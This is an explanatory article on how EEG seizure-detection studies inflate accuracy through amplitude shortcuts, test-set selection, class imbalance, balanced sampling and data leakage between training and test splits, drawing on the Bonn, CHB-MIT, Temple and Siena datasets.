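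New labels can also change what a score appears to mean. *Performance comparison of bio-inspired and learning-based clustering analysis with machine learning techniques* describes a 13-layer neural network by Acharya and colleagues that separated "normal, pre-ictal, and seizure" EEG with 88.67 per cent accuracy. Darankoum and colleagues identify its data as the Bonn recordings. The original Bonn paper says only that the patients' non-seizure segments came from seizure-free intervals, not how long before a seizure they were recorded. The label "pre-ictal" therefore suggests an ability to predict seizures, which researchers cannot test with these recordings.

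### How far amplitude alone could go

Andrzejak and colleagues give typical amplitudes of a few microvolts on the scalp and around 100 microvolts inside the skull, and say that voltages can exceed 1,000 microvolts during seizures. All five sets contain the same number of readings, but the compressed file for set E, which holds the seizure recordings, is 747 kB on University Hospital Bonn's page, while the others are 560 to 611 kB. This is probably because larger voltages need more digits.

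A detector could label a segment a seizure whenever its voltage exceeds 300 microvolts. At typical amplitudes, this rule would correctly label almost all of the 200 scalp segments as non-seizure. Its mistakes would be among the 300 segments from patients, because discharges between seizures can exceed the threshold and some seizure segments may stay below it. If it labelled 90 per cent of those 300 correctly, its accuracy on the whole dataset would be about (200 + 270)/500, or 94 per cent.

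The 90 per cent is an assumption for illustration, but the arithmetic also applies to more elaborate programs. If a program correctly labels all the scalp segments and a fraction *a* of the patients' segments, its accuracy on the full dataset is 0.4 + 0.6*a*. A program with 97 per cent accuracy on the patients' segments would therefore score 98.2 per cent overall. The scalp segments raise the score without improving the program's ability to recognise a patient's seizures.

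Some published programs are similar to this rule. Tzallas and colleagues measured the signal's energy in different frequency bands and time windows, added its total energy, and compressed the results to between three and six numbers. Energy is the sum of squared amplitudes, so these numbers depend heavily on the size of the waves. They tried 32 settings, and 28 of them gave 100 per cent accuracy on A against E, so this comparison is too easy to show which setting is best.

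The 2001 study compared each segment with surrogates that had the same voltage values and almost the same frequency content, so differences in amplitude or frequency could not explain its results. A classifier trained directly on the files has no such control and can use any difference that helps it separate the classes.

Dividing each segment by its own standard deviation removes the difference in amplitude. Before scaling, the formula 4AfT gives a line length over 23.6 seconds of about 19,000 microvolts for a 10 Hz scalp rhythm of 20 microvolts. A 5 Hz seizure rhythm of 500 microvolts has a line length of about 236,000 microvolts, more than 12 times as long. After scaling, only frequency matters, so the seizure's line length is half that of the scalp rhythm, and a program that had learned to treat long line lengths as seizures would be wrong.

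Many papers standardise their data in a way that preserves the size differences between segments. Tabibu and Abhyankar, for example, subtract the training set's mean from each column of numbers and divide by the training set's standard deviation. This changes the units, but a large seizure segment is still large compared with the others.

Most of the nine features that Lu and colleagues use ignore amplitude. For example, sample entropy measures how often two stretches of signal that match for a few readings also match at the next one. Two readings match if they differ by less than 0.2 times the segment's standard deviation, so multiplying the signal by ten does not change the result. With such features, four kinds of classifier separated healthy, interictal and seizure segments with accuracies from 93.3 to 97.5 per cent. Low entropy and low complexity made the program more likely to label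 a segment as a seizure, which fits the regular rhythm of many seizures. Srinivasan and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on normal against seizure segments with approximate entropy, which is closely related to sample entropy.

The Bonn scores therefore do not depend on amplitude alone. But scaling the recordings to the same amplitude does not remove every effect of the electrode, because it leaves each recording's mix of frequencies unchanged. The skull and scalp blur the signal and weaken some frequencies more than others, and a scalp electrode averages over more nerve cells than one inside the skull.

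### The same 500 segments, again and again

Developers usually choose among several versions of their program, and on the Bonn data they often choose by the score they later publish. Tzallas and colleagues are unusually open about this and report results for all 1,280 networks they trained. For E against the other sets, the 32 settings averaged 97.94 per cent accuracy, ranging from 96.24 to 99.28. For A, D and E as three classes, the average was 94.81 per cent and the best was 97.73. Their comparison with other researchers' methods uses the best settings. They had also tried other ways of calculating the spectrum and kept the one that gave better results.

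Picking the best of 32 settings by test score is a form of data leakage. The best score is higher than the average partly because some settings really are better and partly because of luck. Separating the two effects would require new recordings.

The same selection happens across the whole field. Imagine 100 programs that would each be right for 99 per cent of an unlimited supply of similar segments. On 500 segments, each makes five errors on average. The chance that a particular program makes none is 0.99^500, or 0.66 per cent. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 has a perfect score is

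1 − (1 − 0.0066)^100 ≈ 0.48.

There is thus a probability of almost one half that someone can publish 100 per cent with a program no better than the other 99. Real programs tend to fail on the same difficult segments, so their scores vary less than in this example. But teams read about what worked on these files and build on it instead of each submitting one finished program, so the choices of later teams also depend on the test data.

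Small gains in accuracy near 100 per cent mean very little. On 500 segments, improving from 99.2 to 99.6 per cent means making two errors instead of four. If a study uses only sets A and E, a single segment changes the accuracy by half a percentage point.

Only the segments that two programs classify differently can show which is better. A program that scores 99.2 per cent makes four errors on the 500 segments. In the most favourable case, a new program that makes two errors corrects two of those four and adds none. If the programs were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so both differences would favour the new program with a probability of 1/4. Even a new program without errors would correct only four, and the probability of all four differences favouring it by chance is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. This is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so results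 on these files cannot show that any program is better than one that scores 99.2 per cent. The calculation also treats the segments as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Papers still present such gains as progress. Al Shiam and colleagues report that their 99.27 per cent surpasses several earlier methods by up to 1.43 percentage points, or about seven segments out of 500. Tabibu and Abhyankar report 98.04 per cent on the one-second pieces and list five earlier results between 97.0 and 98.6 per cent. They warn that the studies split and prepare the data differently, and conclude more modestly that complicated neural networks gain little here over methods that need far less computing.

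### The case for the benchmark

The recordings are still useful for repeating published analyses and comparing methods. The five compressed files total about three megabytes, and University Hospital Bonn provides them free, asking only for a correct citation. Ikizler and Ekim ran all their experiments, 160 combinations of sets, features and segment lengths, on an ordinary personal computer. A student can repeat a published analysis in an afternoon and check whether it works as described. Everyone starts from the same clean signals, so if two methods also use the same split, a large difference in their scores comes from the methods.

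Unsuitable methods also fail on these files, sometimes badly. Tabibu and Abhyankar tested logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. Its accuracy was 81 per cent, hardly better than the 80 per cent it would have scored by never reporting a seizure. It gave a random seizure piece a higher score than a random non-seizure piece 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

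They conclude that a linear rule cannot separate the seizures in this dataset, but the choice of inputs probably explains much of the failure. They describe the 178 numbers in each row as precomputed features, but the numbers are evidently raw voltages from about one second of recording, since 23 × 178 is 4,094, almost exactly the number of readings in a Bonn segment. A wave swings above and below zero at unpredictable moments, so a weighted sum of its voltages carries almost no information about its size or regularity. With Lu and colleagues' nine features as inputs, a form of logistic regression reached 96.1 per cent on the three-class task. A developer who sees such a failure on Bonn learns with little effort that the inputs do not suit the classifier.

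Researchers can also use the recordings only for testing. Darankoum and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from electrodes in the brains of 100 epileptic mice, then tested them on the human recordings without further training. Their best network, which used a transformer (a design that weighs the relations between different parts of its input), reached an F1 score of 0.935 on C against E and 0.888 on all five sets. The team scaled the human signals with the mean and variance of non-seizure sets, so the test used some knowledge of the labels.

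The test also revealed a weakness in a simpler network. On mice, its F1 score was 0.818, fairly close to the transformer's 0.868. On the human sets A, B and E, it found 95 per cent of the seizure pieces but had an F1 score of only 0.638. These two figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the pieces from healthy volunteers, compared with about 10 per cent for the transformer.

Andrzejak and colleagues shared the Bonn recordings so that others could develop better methods of signal analysis. They never proposed them as a test of whether a detector is ready for patients. Later users made that connection, though some were careful. Lu and colleagues state that their study does not evaluate continuous clinical EEG or real-world diagnosis. Tzallas and colleagues call their method suitable for "real clinical conditions", but in their conclusion they name the removal of artifacts as a limitation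 and ask for further tests in the clinic. They also point out that their program labels fixed-length segments that someone else has selected, and would need changes to find suspicious stretches in a long recording.

Darankoum and colleagues had continuous recordings from mice, so they could measure how much performance fell when the transformer had to locate seizures rather than classify segments. It had an F1 score of 0.868 on segments that contained either only seizure or only background. When it had to mark the start and end of each seizure to within one second, the best version scored 0.565.

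## 2009 to 2018: Continuous recordings and the problem of false alarms

Developers can run the same kind of test on continuous recordings from people. In June 2010, a team from Children's Hospital Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a set of such recordings called CHB-MIT. *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database* (Guttag, 2010) describes 23 cases from 22 children and young people aged 1.5 to 22. Two of the cases are from the same girl, recorded a year and a half apart. Drugs had failed to control the patients' seizures, so doctors withdrew the medication and monitored the patients for up to several days to find out whether surgery might help. The team added a 24th case in December 2010, which brought the total to 198 seizures.

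Most files contain one hour of scalp EEG from 23 channels. The recordings include sleep and artifacts, and labels give the start and end of every seizure. File names show which case each recording belongs to, so developers can keep a patient's data out of the test set if it was used for training, provided they treat the girl's two cases as one person. Seizures are rare, as they are in practice. *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection* (Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza, 2023) reports 3.2 hours of seizures in 983 hours of recording, or 0.32 per cent, so a program that never reported a seizure would be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

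Papers that use CHB-MIT do not all test on the same seizures. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) excludes three recordings with a total of 13 seizures because they use a different electrode reference, leaving 185 seizures. It also points out that the seizure labels come in two formats, and that a mistake in reading them can silently mislabel 158 seizures as normal EEG.

The Temple University seizure corpus has many more patients. *The Temple University Hospital Seizure Detection Corpus* (Shah, von Weltin and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with 315 patients and 504 hours of EEG. The team built it partly because high scores on CHB-MIT had "not been representative of clinical performance". Reading the hospital's whole archive would have cost too much, so they used keywords from doctors' reports and two existing detectors to find sessions likely to contain seizures, and trained students marked the seizures.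 Seizures make up about 7 per cent of the corpus, compared with an estimated 0.2 per cent of the archive. The corpus has since grown to 675 people and 4,029 seizures, according to the *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, a guide to testing detectors from the Swiss university EPFL.

Temple is therefore good for testing a detector on many kinds of patients and seizures, but its files are excerpts of at most an hour, chosen because they probably contained seizures. In most long recordings, seizures are much rarer. *LookAroundNet* (Sverrisson and Guðmundsson, 2026) reports that seizures make up about 5 per cent of Temple but only 0.08 per cent of SeizeIT1, a Belgian collection of recordings that last several days.

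### A detector for each patient

Ali Shoeb, a doctoral student at MIT, used the Boston recordings to develop a patient-specific detector, which learns from earlier seizures of the patient it will monitor. *Application of machine learning to epileptic seizure onset detection and treatment* (Shoeb, 2009) tested it on 844 hours of EEG from 23 patients. *Application of Machine Learning To Epileptic Seizure Detection* (Shoeb and Guttag, 2010) extended the test to 916 hours and 24 patients, one of them an adult from another hospital.

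They trained a separate detector for each patient because seizures differ greatly between people but tend to look alike within one person, as long as they start in the same part of the brain. The EEG at the start of one patient's seizure can resemble harmless activity in another. A general detector therefore has to compromise between missing seizures in the first patient and raising false alarms in the second, whereas a patient-specific detector can learn what is normal for that person.

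For every two seconds of EEG, the program measures the energy in eight frequency bands on each of 18 channels, which gives 144 numbers. It combines the numbers from three successive stretches into a set of 432, which captures how the pattern develops over six seconds. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, then labels those six seconds as seizure or non-seizure. It trains on the first 20 seconds of each available seizure and on at least 24 hours of the patient's other EEG. Shoeb and Guttag took the classifier's settings from an earlier dataset and used them for every patient, so they did not tune them on the test recordings.

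For each test they held out a whole record, usually an hour long, and trained on the patient's other records. They decided against holding out short pieces because pieces recorded moments apart are so similar that the results would have been misleadingly good. Testing on a patient whose earlier seizures are in the training data is fair here, since the detector would be used the same way.

The detector found 96 per cent of the 173 seizures. It detected half of them within 3 seconds of the start and 91 per cent within 10 seconds, with an average delay of 4.6 seconds. The median patient had 2 false alarms per day. One patient had 20, because harmless bursts of activity looked much like the start of that patient's seizures. Waiting to see whether a burst continued would have prevented many of these false alarms but delayed the detection of real seizures. Another patient had a seizure that began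 with a train of spikes instead of the usual rhythm, and the detector took 55 seconds to detect it.

Shoeb and Guttag also ran Reveal, a commercial general detector, on the same recordings. It found 61 per cent of the seizures and raised 33 false alarms per day. The two detectors differ in more than the patients they were trained on, so patient-specific training may not explain the whole gap. But Pale and colleagues later trained patient-specific and general versions of the same type of classifier on CHB-MIT, and the patient-specific versions again did better on average.

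Detectors that use recordings from inside the skull can perform better still. *Laelaps* describes patient-specific detectors for 18 people with 24 to 128 intracranial electrodes each. The developers trained them on only one or two seizures per person and reported no false alarms in 2,656 hours of recordings. Progress since 2010 is harder to see in detectors that use scalp recordings. *Single-channel seizure detection with clinical confirmation of seizure locations using CHB-MIT dataset* lists four later patient-specific neural networks with sensitivities of 95 to 99 per cent and 0.08 to 0.66 false alarms per hour, or about 2 to 16 per day.

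Before a patient-specific detector can be used, someone has to record and label seizures from the new patient. Shoeb and Guttag tested how many seizures the detector needs, using five randomly chosen patients. When trained on one seizure, it missed more than 45 per cent of the others. When trained on three, it missed less than 5 per cent. Recording three seizures takes a day and a half if a patient has two a day. It would take around twelve days at the average rate among the ten adults with implants under the skin in the 2025 study by Viana and colleagues, which was about one seizure every four days.

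Shoeb and Guttag argue that the labels come from information that clinical care already supplies. This is reasonable for patients in an epilepsy monitoring unit, where staff look for seizures anyway. But if nobody has noticed an intensive care patient's seizures yet, the detector has no labeled seizures from that patient to train on, and it needs to find the first one.

### How many alarms are real

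Many Bonn papers report a sensitivity and a specificity of 99 per cent. A program that kept both on a continuous recording would wrongly flag 1 per cent of the seizure-free segments. A day contains about 3,660 segments of 23.6 seconds, almost all of them seizure-free, so the program would wrongly flag about 37 a day.

The number of real seizures is much smaller. The 65 hospital patients in the test set of Dan and colleagues had 398 seizures in 4,360 hours, or 2.2 per day. This is high for people with epilepsy, since the researchers included only patients who had at least one seizure during their stay. If each seizure counts once, the program finds 0.99 × 2.2 ≈ 2.2 of them per day, and its precision is

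2.2/(2.2 + 37) ≈ 6 per cent.

Staff would respond to about 18 flags for each real seizure. With a specificity of 99.9 per cent, there would be about 4 false flags per day and precision would rise to 37 per cent. For nine out of ten flags to mark real seizures, specificity would have to be about 99.993 per cent, far above the 99.3 per cent that a perfect score on the Bonn files can support.

The next table shows the same calculation for several datasets. The program's sensitivity stays at 99 per cent, and only the share of seizure segments changes. Each segment of a seizure counts separately.

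| Recordings | Share of seizures | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, A / E | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Bonn, all sets | 20% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Temple, 2018 version | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| CHB-MIT | 0.32% | 24% | 76% |
| SeizeIT1 | 0.08% | 7% | 44% |

The two programs perform almost equally well on the Bonn data, but on SeizeIT1 one has six times the precision of the other.

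The number of alarms also depends on how a detector handles neighbouring flags. If chewing causes three false flags in a row, most detectors combine them into one alarm. Dan and colleagues, for example, merge events less than 90 seconds apart. If the 37 false flags came in runs of three, merging would leave about 12 false alarms and raise the precision to 15 per cent. But merging helps only when the mistakes cluster. If the 37 flags were scattered at random over the day, the 90-second rule would still leave about 35 false alarms.

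Shorter segments have the opposite effect. A day has 86,400 one-second segments, so a specificity of 99 per cent means 864 false flags before merging. Specificity therefore means little without the segment length. If Shoeb and Guttag's detector makes a decision every two seconds, its 2 false alarms per day correspond to a specificity of roughly 99.995 per cent. At 2.2 seizures per day, about half of its alarms would be real, compared with 4 per cent for Reveal. For the adults with implants, who had a seizure every four days, only about 11 per cent of alarms would be real at the same false alarm rate.

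Published detectors can also score high percentages and still raise many false alarms. *Wearable Epilepsy Seizure Detection on FPGA With Spiking Neural Networks* describes a detector with 99.3 per cent accuracy on data from CHB-MIT. It detected every seizure examined, but raised 0.3 false alarms per hour, or about 7 per day. A review of multichannel detectors found the same median rate, with a range from 0.08 to 5.38 per hour, and a median sensitivity of 81 per cent. The review is cited in *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, a protocol for a clinical trial. Clinicians and patients want less than one false alarm per day from a wearable device, according to Pale and colleagues.

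### Balanced samples

Developers could have used CHB-MIT to test how their programs cope when seizures are rare. Many studies lost this advantage by keeping all the seizures but only a small sample of the remaining EEG. *A Robust Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Classification of Seizures Against Non-seizures* (2018), for example, cut the recordings into 23-second segments, almost the same length as those from Bonn. This gave 665 segments that contained seizure activity and about 153,000 that did not. Each experiment used only 665 of the seizure-free segments, chosen at random, or a little over four hours of EEG.

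A smaller dataset makes training faster, and a balanced one makes it easier to see how well a program separates the two classes. Random sampling doesn't bias specificity, and a reader who knows the sensitivity and specificity on a balanced sample can calculate the precision for any share of seizures, as in the table above.

Accuracy, precision and F1 score apply only to the sample's mix of seizure and seizure-free segments. A program with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity has an F1 score of 0.99 when half the segments contain seizures, but 0.39 on all of CHB-MIT. A small sample also leaves the specificity uncertain. Even if a program flagged none of 665 independent seizure-free segments, the 95 per cent lower bound on its specificity would be 99.55 per cent, which would still allow 17 false flags per day.

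Some studies also make the seizure-free class easier to classify by leaving out difficult stretches. In *Exploration of Hyperdimensional Computing Strategies for Enhanced Learning on Epileptic Seizure Detection*, Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2022) took no seizure-free samples from the minute before a seizure or the 15 minutes after one. They argue that the EEG there may still contain seizure patterns, and that an alarm that starts slightly early or lasts slightly too long does the patient little harm. But their 2023 paper reports that false positives occur most often around seizures, so leaving out these stretches probably produces fewer false positives than testing on a continuous recording.

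Balancing only the training data is much less of a problem. *Comparison of Empirical Mode Decomposition, Wavelets, and Different Machine Learning Approaches* trained each patient's detector on some of the seizure segments and an equal number of non-seizure segments from the early part of the recordings, then tested it on the later part. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson also trained on data with a high proportion of seizures but tested on complete recordings. A detector trained this way overestimates the probability of a seizure, so they raised its threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.85 after trying different values on separate validation data.

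*Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset* (2024) finds that most earlier studies failed to deal with all three main practical difficulties: seizures are rare, patients differ, and detectors need to find whole seizures instead of classifying random segments.

### The same patients with more of the recording

In *Multi-Centroid Hyperdimensional Computing Approach for Epileptic Seizure Detection*, Pale and colleagues measured how much such choices change the results. They tested programs that turn each stretch of EEG into a very long string of bits and compare it with a typical string for each class. They used CHB-MIT data with equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure EEG, then with five and ten times as much non-seizure as seizure EEG. They combined the F1 scores for whole seizures and for seizure time into one score. The standard program's score fell from 80 per cent on the balanced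 data to 60 per cent with ten times as much non-seizure EEG. The score of an improved version, which stores several typical strings per class, fell from 83 to 73 per cent.

The improvement was 3 percentage points on balanced data but 13 on the more realistic one-to-ten mixture. The balanced test therefore made both methods look better and hid most of the difference between them. Even one to ten is far from the real proportion in CHB-MIT, which is about one to 300.

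Part of the fall comes from the larger amount of non-seizure EEG. If a program has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, ten times as much non-seizure EEG produces ten times as many false positives. This lowers its precision from 90 to 47 per cent and its F1 score from 0.90 to 0.62, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

In their 2023 study, Pale and colleagues trained patient-specific random forests on features such as line length and the power in different frequency bands, calculated over four-second windows. They compared five versions of CHB-MIT. Two were samples, one with equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure EEG and one with ten times as much non-seizure EEG as seizure EEG. The other three contained the complete recordings, divided into one-hour files, four-hour files, or files that each ran from the end of one seizure to the end of the next.

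On both samples, the programs found nearly all of the seizures. On the complete recordings they found between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on how the researchers had divided the files. The versions also differ in how much non-seizure EEG the programs trained on and how often the researchers retrained them, so the test data do not explain the whole difference. Precision was much lower when the programs had to wait for the next seizure before learning from new data, and hours of unfamiliar background could pass in the meantime.

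The estimated false-alarm rate was also much higher on the samples than on the complete recordings, for two reasons. Programs trained on a small sample had seen too little normal EEG to recognise it reliably. The balanced version also contains only about 16 minutes of EEG per patient on average, so one false alarm becomes 90 when converted to a daily rate. Pale and colleagues conclude that samples are useful for early experiments but unsuitable for estimating false alarms, and that final results should come from all the data.

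They also changed the order of training and testing. In leave-one-seizure-out testing, the program trains on all of a patient's other seizures, including later ones. In time-series cross-validation, it trains only on earlier recordings, as a real device would have to. F1 scores for whole seizures were 3 to 7 per cent higher with the leave-one-out method. Some of this difference comes from the amount of training data, since a program tested on a patient's second seizure in time-series cross-validation has only the first to learn from. But a new patient's detector would also have little data at first. Shoeb and Guttag's test also allowed training on later records, so their 96 per cent applies to a detector already trained on most of a patient's available seizures. It would probably perform worse in its first days of use.

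Scores depend on the metric even when the program and data stay the same. On the balanced sample, the random forests found nearly every seizure but missed parts of many of them, so sensitivity was lower when Pale and colleagues scored every moment separately. Precision was lower when they counted whole events, because many false detections were short. A false detection lasting a few seconds adds little to the total time wrongly flagged but still counts as a full false alarm.

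Scoring by time also gives long seizures more weight. *Epileptic seizure detection using CHB-MIT dataset* reports that seizures in CHB-MIT last from 7 to 753 seconds, so the longest counts as much as 107 of the shortest. A program could miss many short seizures and still have a high sensitivity by time.

Averaging precision across files can also hide false alarms. Suppose a detector finds one seizure in each of ten test files, with no false alarms in nine of them and 19 in the tenth, perhaps because of a bad electrode. Its precision is 100 per cent in nine files and 5 per cent in the tenth, so the average is about 90 per cent. But only 10 of its 29 alarms are real, a precision of 34 per cent. Pale and colleagues therefore recommend joining the predictions from all files before calculating a score.

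## 2017 onwards: Splitting the data by segment or by patient

Pale and colleagues tested each program on the same patient it was trained on, which is the right test for a patient-specific detector. Studies that split their segments at random also test on patients who appear in the training data, but many present the result as an estimate for patients in general. This is data leakage, because the program has already learned something about the people in the test. The leakage is most severe when training and test segments come from the same few seconds of EEG, as they do in a popular version of the Bonn data.

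### The one-second rows

In 2017, the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI) released the version of the Bonn dataset that Tabibu and Abhyankar later used. It contains 11,500 one-second rows in shuffled order, 23 from each segment. *Open and free EEG datasets for epilepsy diagnosis* (Handa, Mathur and Goel, 2021), which checked the availability of many EEG collections in July 2021, reports that UCI had recently removed this one. It gives no reason for the removal. Researchers have kept using the rows.

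A typical study puts 80 per cent of the rows, chosen at random, in the training set and the rest in the test set. Each test row comes from a segment with 22 other rows. Each of those has a 0.8 probability of being in the training set, so on average 22 × 0.8 = 17.6 of them are. The probability that none are is 0.2^22, or about 4 in 10 million billion. In practice, then, the program has trained on other parts of every segment it is tested on.

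Neighbouring rows are especially similar. The last reading of one row and the first reading of the next are only 6 milliseconds apart, so a single wave can begin in one and end in the other. If a test row has a neighbour on each side, there is a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of them is in the training set.

When rows from the same segment appear in both the training and test sets, a program can label the test rows correctly without learning what seizures have in common. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each test row the label of the most similar training rows. If those rows come from the same segment as the test row, the label is always correct, because all 23 rows of a segment share one label.

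Guhdar, Mstafa and Mohammed (2025), in *Hybrid Deep Learning Model for epileptic seizure classification by using 1D-CNN*, trained a neural network on 80 per cent of the rows and tested it on the rest. They mention no grouping by segment or person. The network missed 3 of 465 seizure rows and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 1,835, for an accuracy of 99.83 per cent. They compare this with nine earlier results on the same rows, ranging from 88.66 to 99.47 per cent.

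Guhdar and colleagues took five measures against overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples instead of learning a general rule. One was to stop training when performance on validation data no longer improved. They describe only a training set and a test set, so it is unclear whether the test rows also served as validation data. A program that had memorised the segments would also do well on these test rows, so we cannot tell from the score whether the measures worked.

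It is unclear how much the leak adds to such scores. Ikizler and Ekim's program was also right for 98 to 100 per cent of whole segments in the easier comparisons, which left little room for improvement. The leak helps only programs flexible enough to use it. Tabibu and Abhyankar's logistic regression had the same kind of random split but did no better than guessing.

Developers can easily avoid this part of the problem. University Hospital Bonn provides each original segment as a separate file, so they can keep the pieces cut from each file together, as Lu and colleagues did. But other segments from the same patient will still be in the training set.

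### Ten people described as 500

Guhdar and colleagues describe the rows as data from 500 subjects. *Comparative Analysis of Epileptic Seizure Prediction* (2023) also reports 500 individuals, and the subtitle of *EpiNet* (Esha, Begum and Rahman, 2024) includes "a 500 Patient Dataset". The 2001 paper describes five healthy volunteers and five patients, and some later papers, such as *Epileptic Seizure Detection* (2018), report this correctly. The mistake probably comes from counting each of the 500 files as a person. Handa and colleagues make a different mistake and describe the UCI version as recordings of one healthy person and four people with epilepsy, apparently because it has five labels.

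The UCI labels also distinguish two groups of rows by the location of a tumour. As Guhdar and colleagues list them, one group comes from a tumour area and the other from healthy tissue in a patient with a tumour elsewhere. Andrzejak and colleagues instead distinguish these two sets by whether the patient's seizures start at the recording site.

Counting 100 patients instead of five makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. A perfect result on 100 unseen patients would put the lower bound on the share of patients a detector works for at 97 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for five. The mistake also makes it seem that keeping each segment's rows together is enough to separate the patients.

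### Leaks before the split

Information about the test data can also leak into a program through steps taken before the data are split. Esha and colleagues averaged the predictions of five classifiers trained on the one-second rows and reported 99.81 per cent accuracy. They list removing outliers, scaling the data and selecting features as steps before the split into training and test sets.

Scaling all the data together usually leaks little, since it passes on only an average and a spread. Removing outliers from the test data is more serious because it changes what the test contains. The test set of Esha and colleagues had only 22 seizure rows. The combined program missed two of them and made no other errors, so its accuracy of 99.81 per cent implies a test set of about 1,050 rows. Seizures made up about 2 per cent of those rows, compared with 20 per cent of the full dataset, and a program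 that never reported a seizure would have scored about 98 per cent.

Esha and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other seizure rows. Their outlier detection method removes rows that differ strongly from even the most similar rows. Large, irregular seizure waves could easily meet this criterion, but a detector in a hospital would have to classify them too.

Feature selection can leak the test labels if it uses the test segments. Suppose that 100 segments have random labels and that a developer has 2,000 yes-or-no features, none of them related to the labels. Each feature agrees with about 50 of the labels, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of the 2,000 will agree with about 67 by chance. If the developer uses all 100 segments to find this feature and then tests it on 20 of them, its expected accuracy is still about 67 per cent. If the developer chooses the feature using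 only the other 80 segments, the expected accuracy on the 20 is the correct 50 per cent.

Overlapping windows cause a leak only with some splits. In *Automated Detection of Epileptic Seizures from EEG*, Kartali, Machidon and colleagues (2026) cut the seizures in CHB-MIT into one-second windows that start every 0.2 seconds, so each overlaps the next by 80 per cent. This produces about five times as many training examples from the same three hours of seizures. The overlap causes no leak because they keep all of a patient's windows on the same side of the split. If the windows were instead split 80/20 at random, about 96 per cent of the test windows would share four fifths of their readings with at least one training window.

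### The same networks with and without shared patients

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues measured the effect of the split directly in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024). They took two neural networks from published studies that had used random splits and, without changing the designs, tested each network twice, once with segments divided at random and once with all of a person's segments on the same side of the split.

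Researchers trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease using EEGs from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's and 49 who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. Each person's EEG was recorded from 19 scalp electrodes for five minutes with eyes open, then cut into two-second segments, about 150 per person. Random ten-fold cross-validation therefore puts about 134 other segments from the same person in the training set for every test segment.

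The other network had to recognise seizures in scalp recordings of 14 adults from Siena, Italy, who had 47 seizures in about 128 hours. Brookshire and colleagues used all 47 minutes of seizures and an equal amount of seizure-free EEG from the beginning of each patient's recordings. They turned each 1.5-second segment into a coloured image showing how its frequencies changed over time.

| Task | People | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, whole people held out |
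|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or memory complaints only | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizure or no seizure | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks. For new people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy on the Alzheimer's task is 43.1 to 64.8 per cent, so the result may be no better than guessing. The interval for seizures is 61.3 to 69.1 per cent, so that network had learned something that applied to new patients, but its advantage over guessing was only about half as large as the random split had suggested.

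The accuracy falls more for Alzheimer's because each person has only one label. With a random split, a program that could only recognise the people in the training set would score 100 per cent on Alzheimer's by looking up each person's diagnosis. On the Siena data it would score 50 per cent, since half of each patient's segments are from seizures. To do better, it would have to learn some difference between seizures and other EEG, although that difference may apply only to the patients in the training set.

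Comparing set A with set E in the Bonn data resembles the Alzheimer's task, because all of a person's segments have the same label. Comparing C or D with E is more like the Siena task, because both sets come from patients. Comparing all the other sets with E combines the two, since the volunteers' segments have one label and the patients' segments have both.

The fall of 14 percentage points on the Siena data has at least two causes, which the experiment does not separate. With a random split, the network trains on other segments of the same seizure it is tested on, which could never happen in use. It also trains on the patient's other seizures, which is legitimate for a patient-specific detector. Holding out one whole seizure at a time would remove only the first advantage. Brookshire and colleagues recognise both possibilities, but argue that patient-specific detectors have limited clinical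 use because every patient would need a large set of labelled recordings. Shoeb and Guttag's results are more encouraging, since their detectors needed only about three seizures for training.

The choice of seizure-free data may also have raised accuracy under the random split. These data came from the start of the recordings, while the seizures occurred later, so the network could have distinguished the two by slow changes in a patient's EEG or electrodes over the day. Such changes would probably be less useful in a new patient.

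The exact size of the drops in accuracy applies only to these networks and datasets. Brookshire and colleagues expect the bias to depend on how well a program can learn each person's peculiarities, and to be larger in diagnostic studies with fewer participants; the Bonn dataset has only ten.

### How often researchers hold out patients

Brookshire and colleagues also examined 63 papers published since 2018 that used deep neural networks to identify brain disorders or seizures in EEG. Only 17 (27 per cent) clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Another 39 split by segment, 3 used both methods in different analyses, and 4 were unclear. Of the 22 papers on seizures, 5 held out whole patients.

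Some of the papers counted as splitting by segment may still be sound. The researchers put a paper in this group if its description of the split did not mention people, so some authors may have split by patient without saying so. The group also included patient-specific detectors, which are supposed to train on the patient's earlier data. The search was not exhaustive either. Even so, a reader of a typical paper in the survey could not rely on its score as an estimate for new patients.

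Patient-level tests seem to be even rarer in seizure prediction. Shafiezadeh, Duma and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of cross-patient approaches for EEG epileptic seizure prediction*, searched three databases for studies of human scalp EEG and read 534 papers in full. Only 21, or 4 per cent, tested on unseen patients. In 11 of these, the researchers first adjusted the program with some of the test patient's data, so only 10 tested it on new patients without adjustment.

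Among those 10 papers, the reviewers' own 2023 study had accuracies of 50 per cent on CHB-MIT and 51 per cent on a private dataset, about the same as guessing. The other accuracies ranged from 59 to 86 per cent, except in one paper that reported 100 per cent. Shafiezadeh and colleagues suspect that this paper used a random split, because its description of the test was unclear. Every study that also tested on familiar patients got better results on them. Prediction is harder than detection, so these scores do not measure how well detectors work, but they do show how much results can differ between the two kinds of test.

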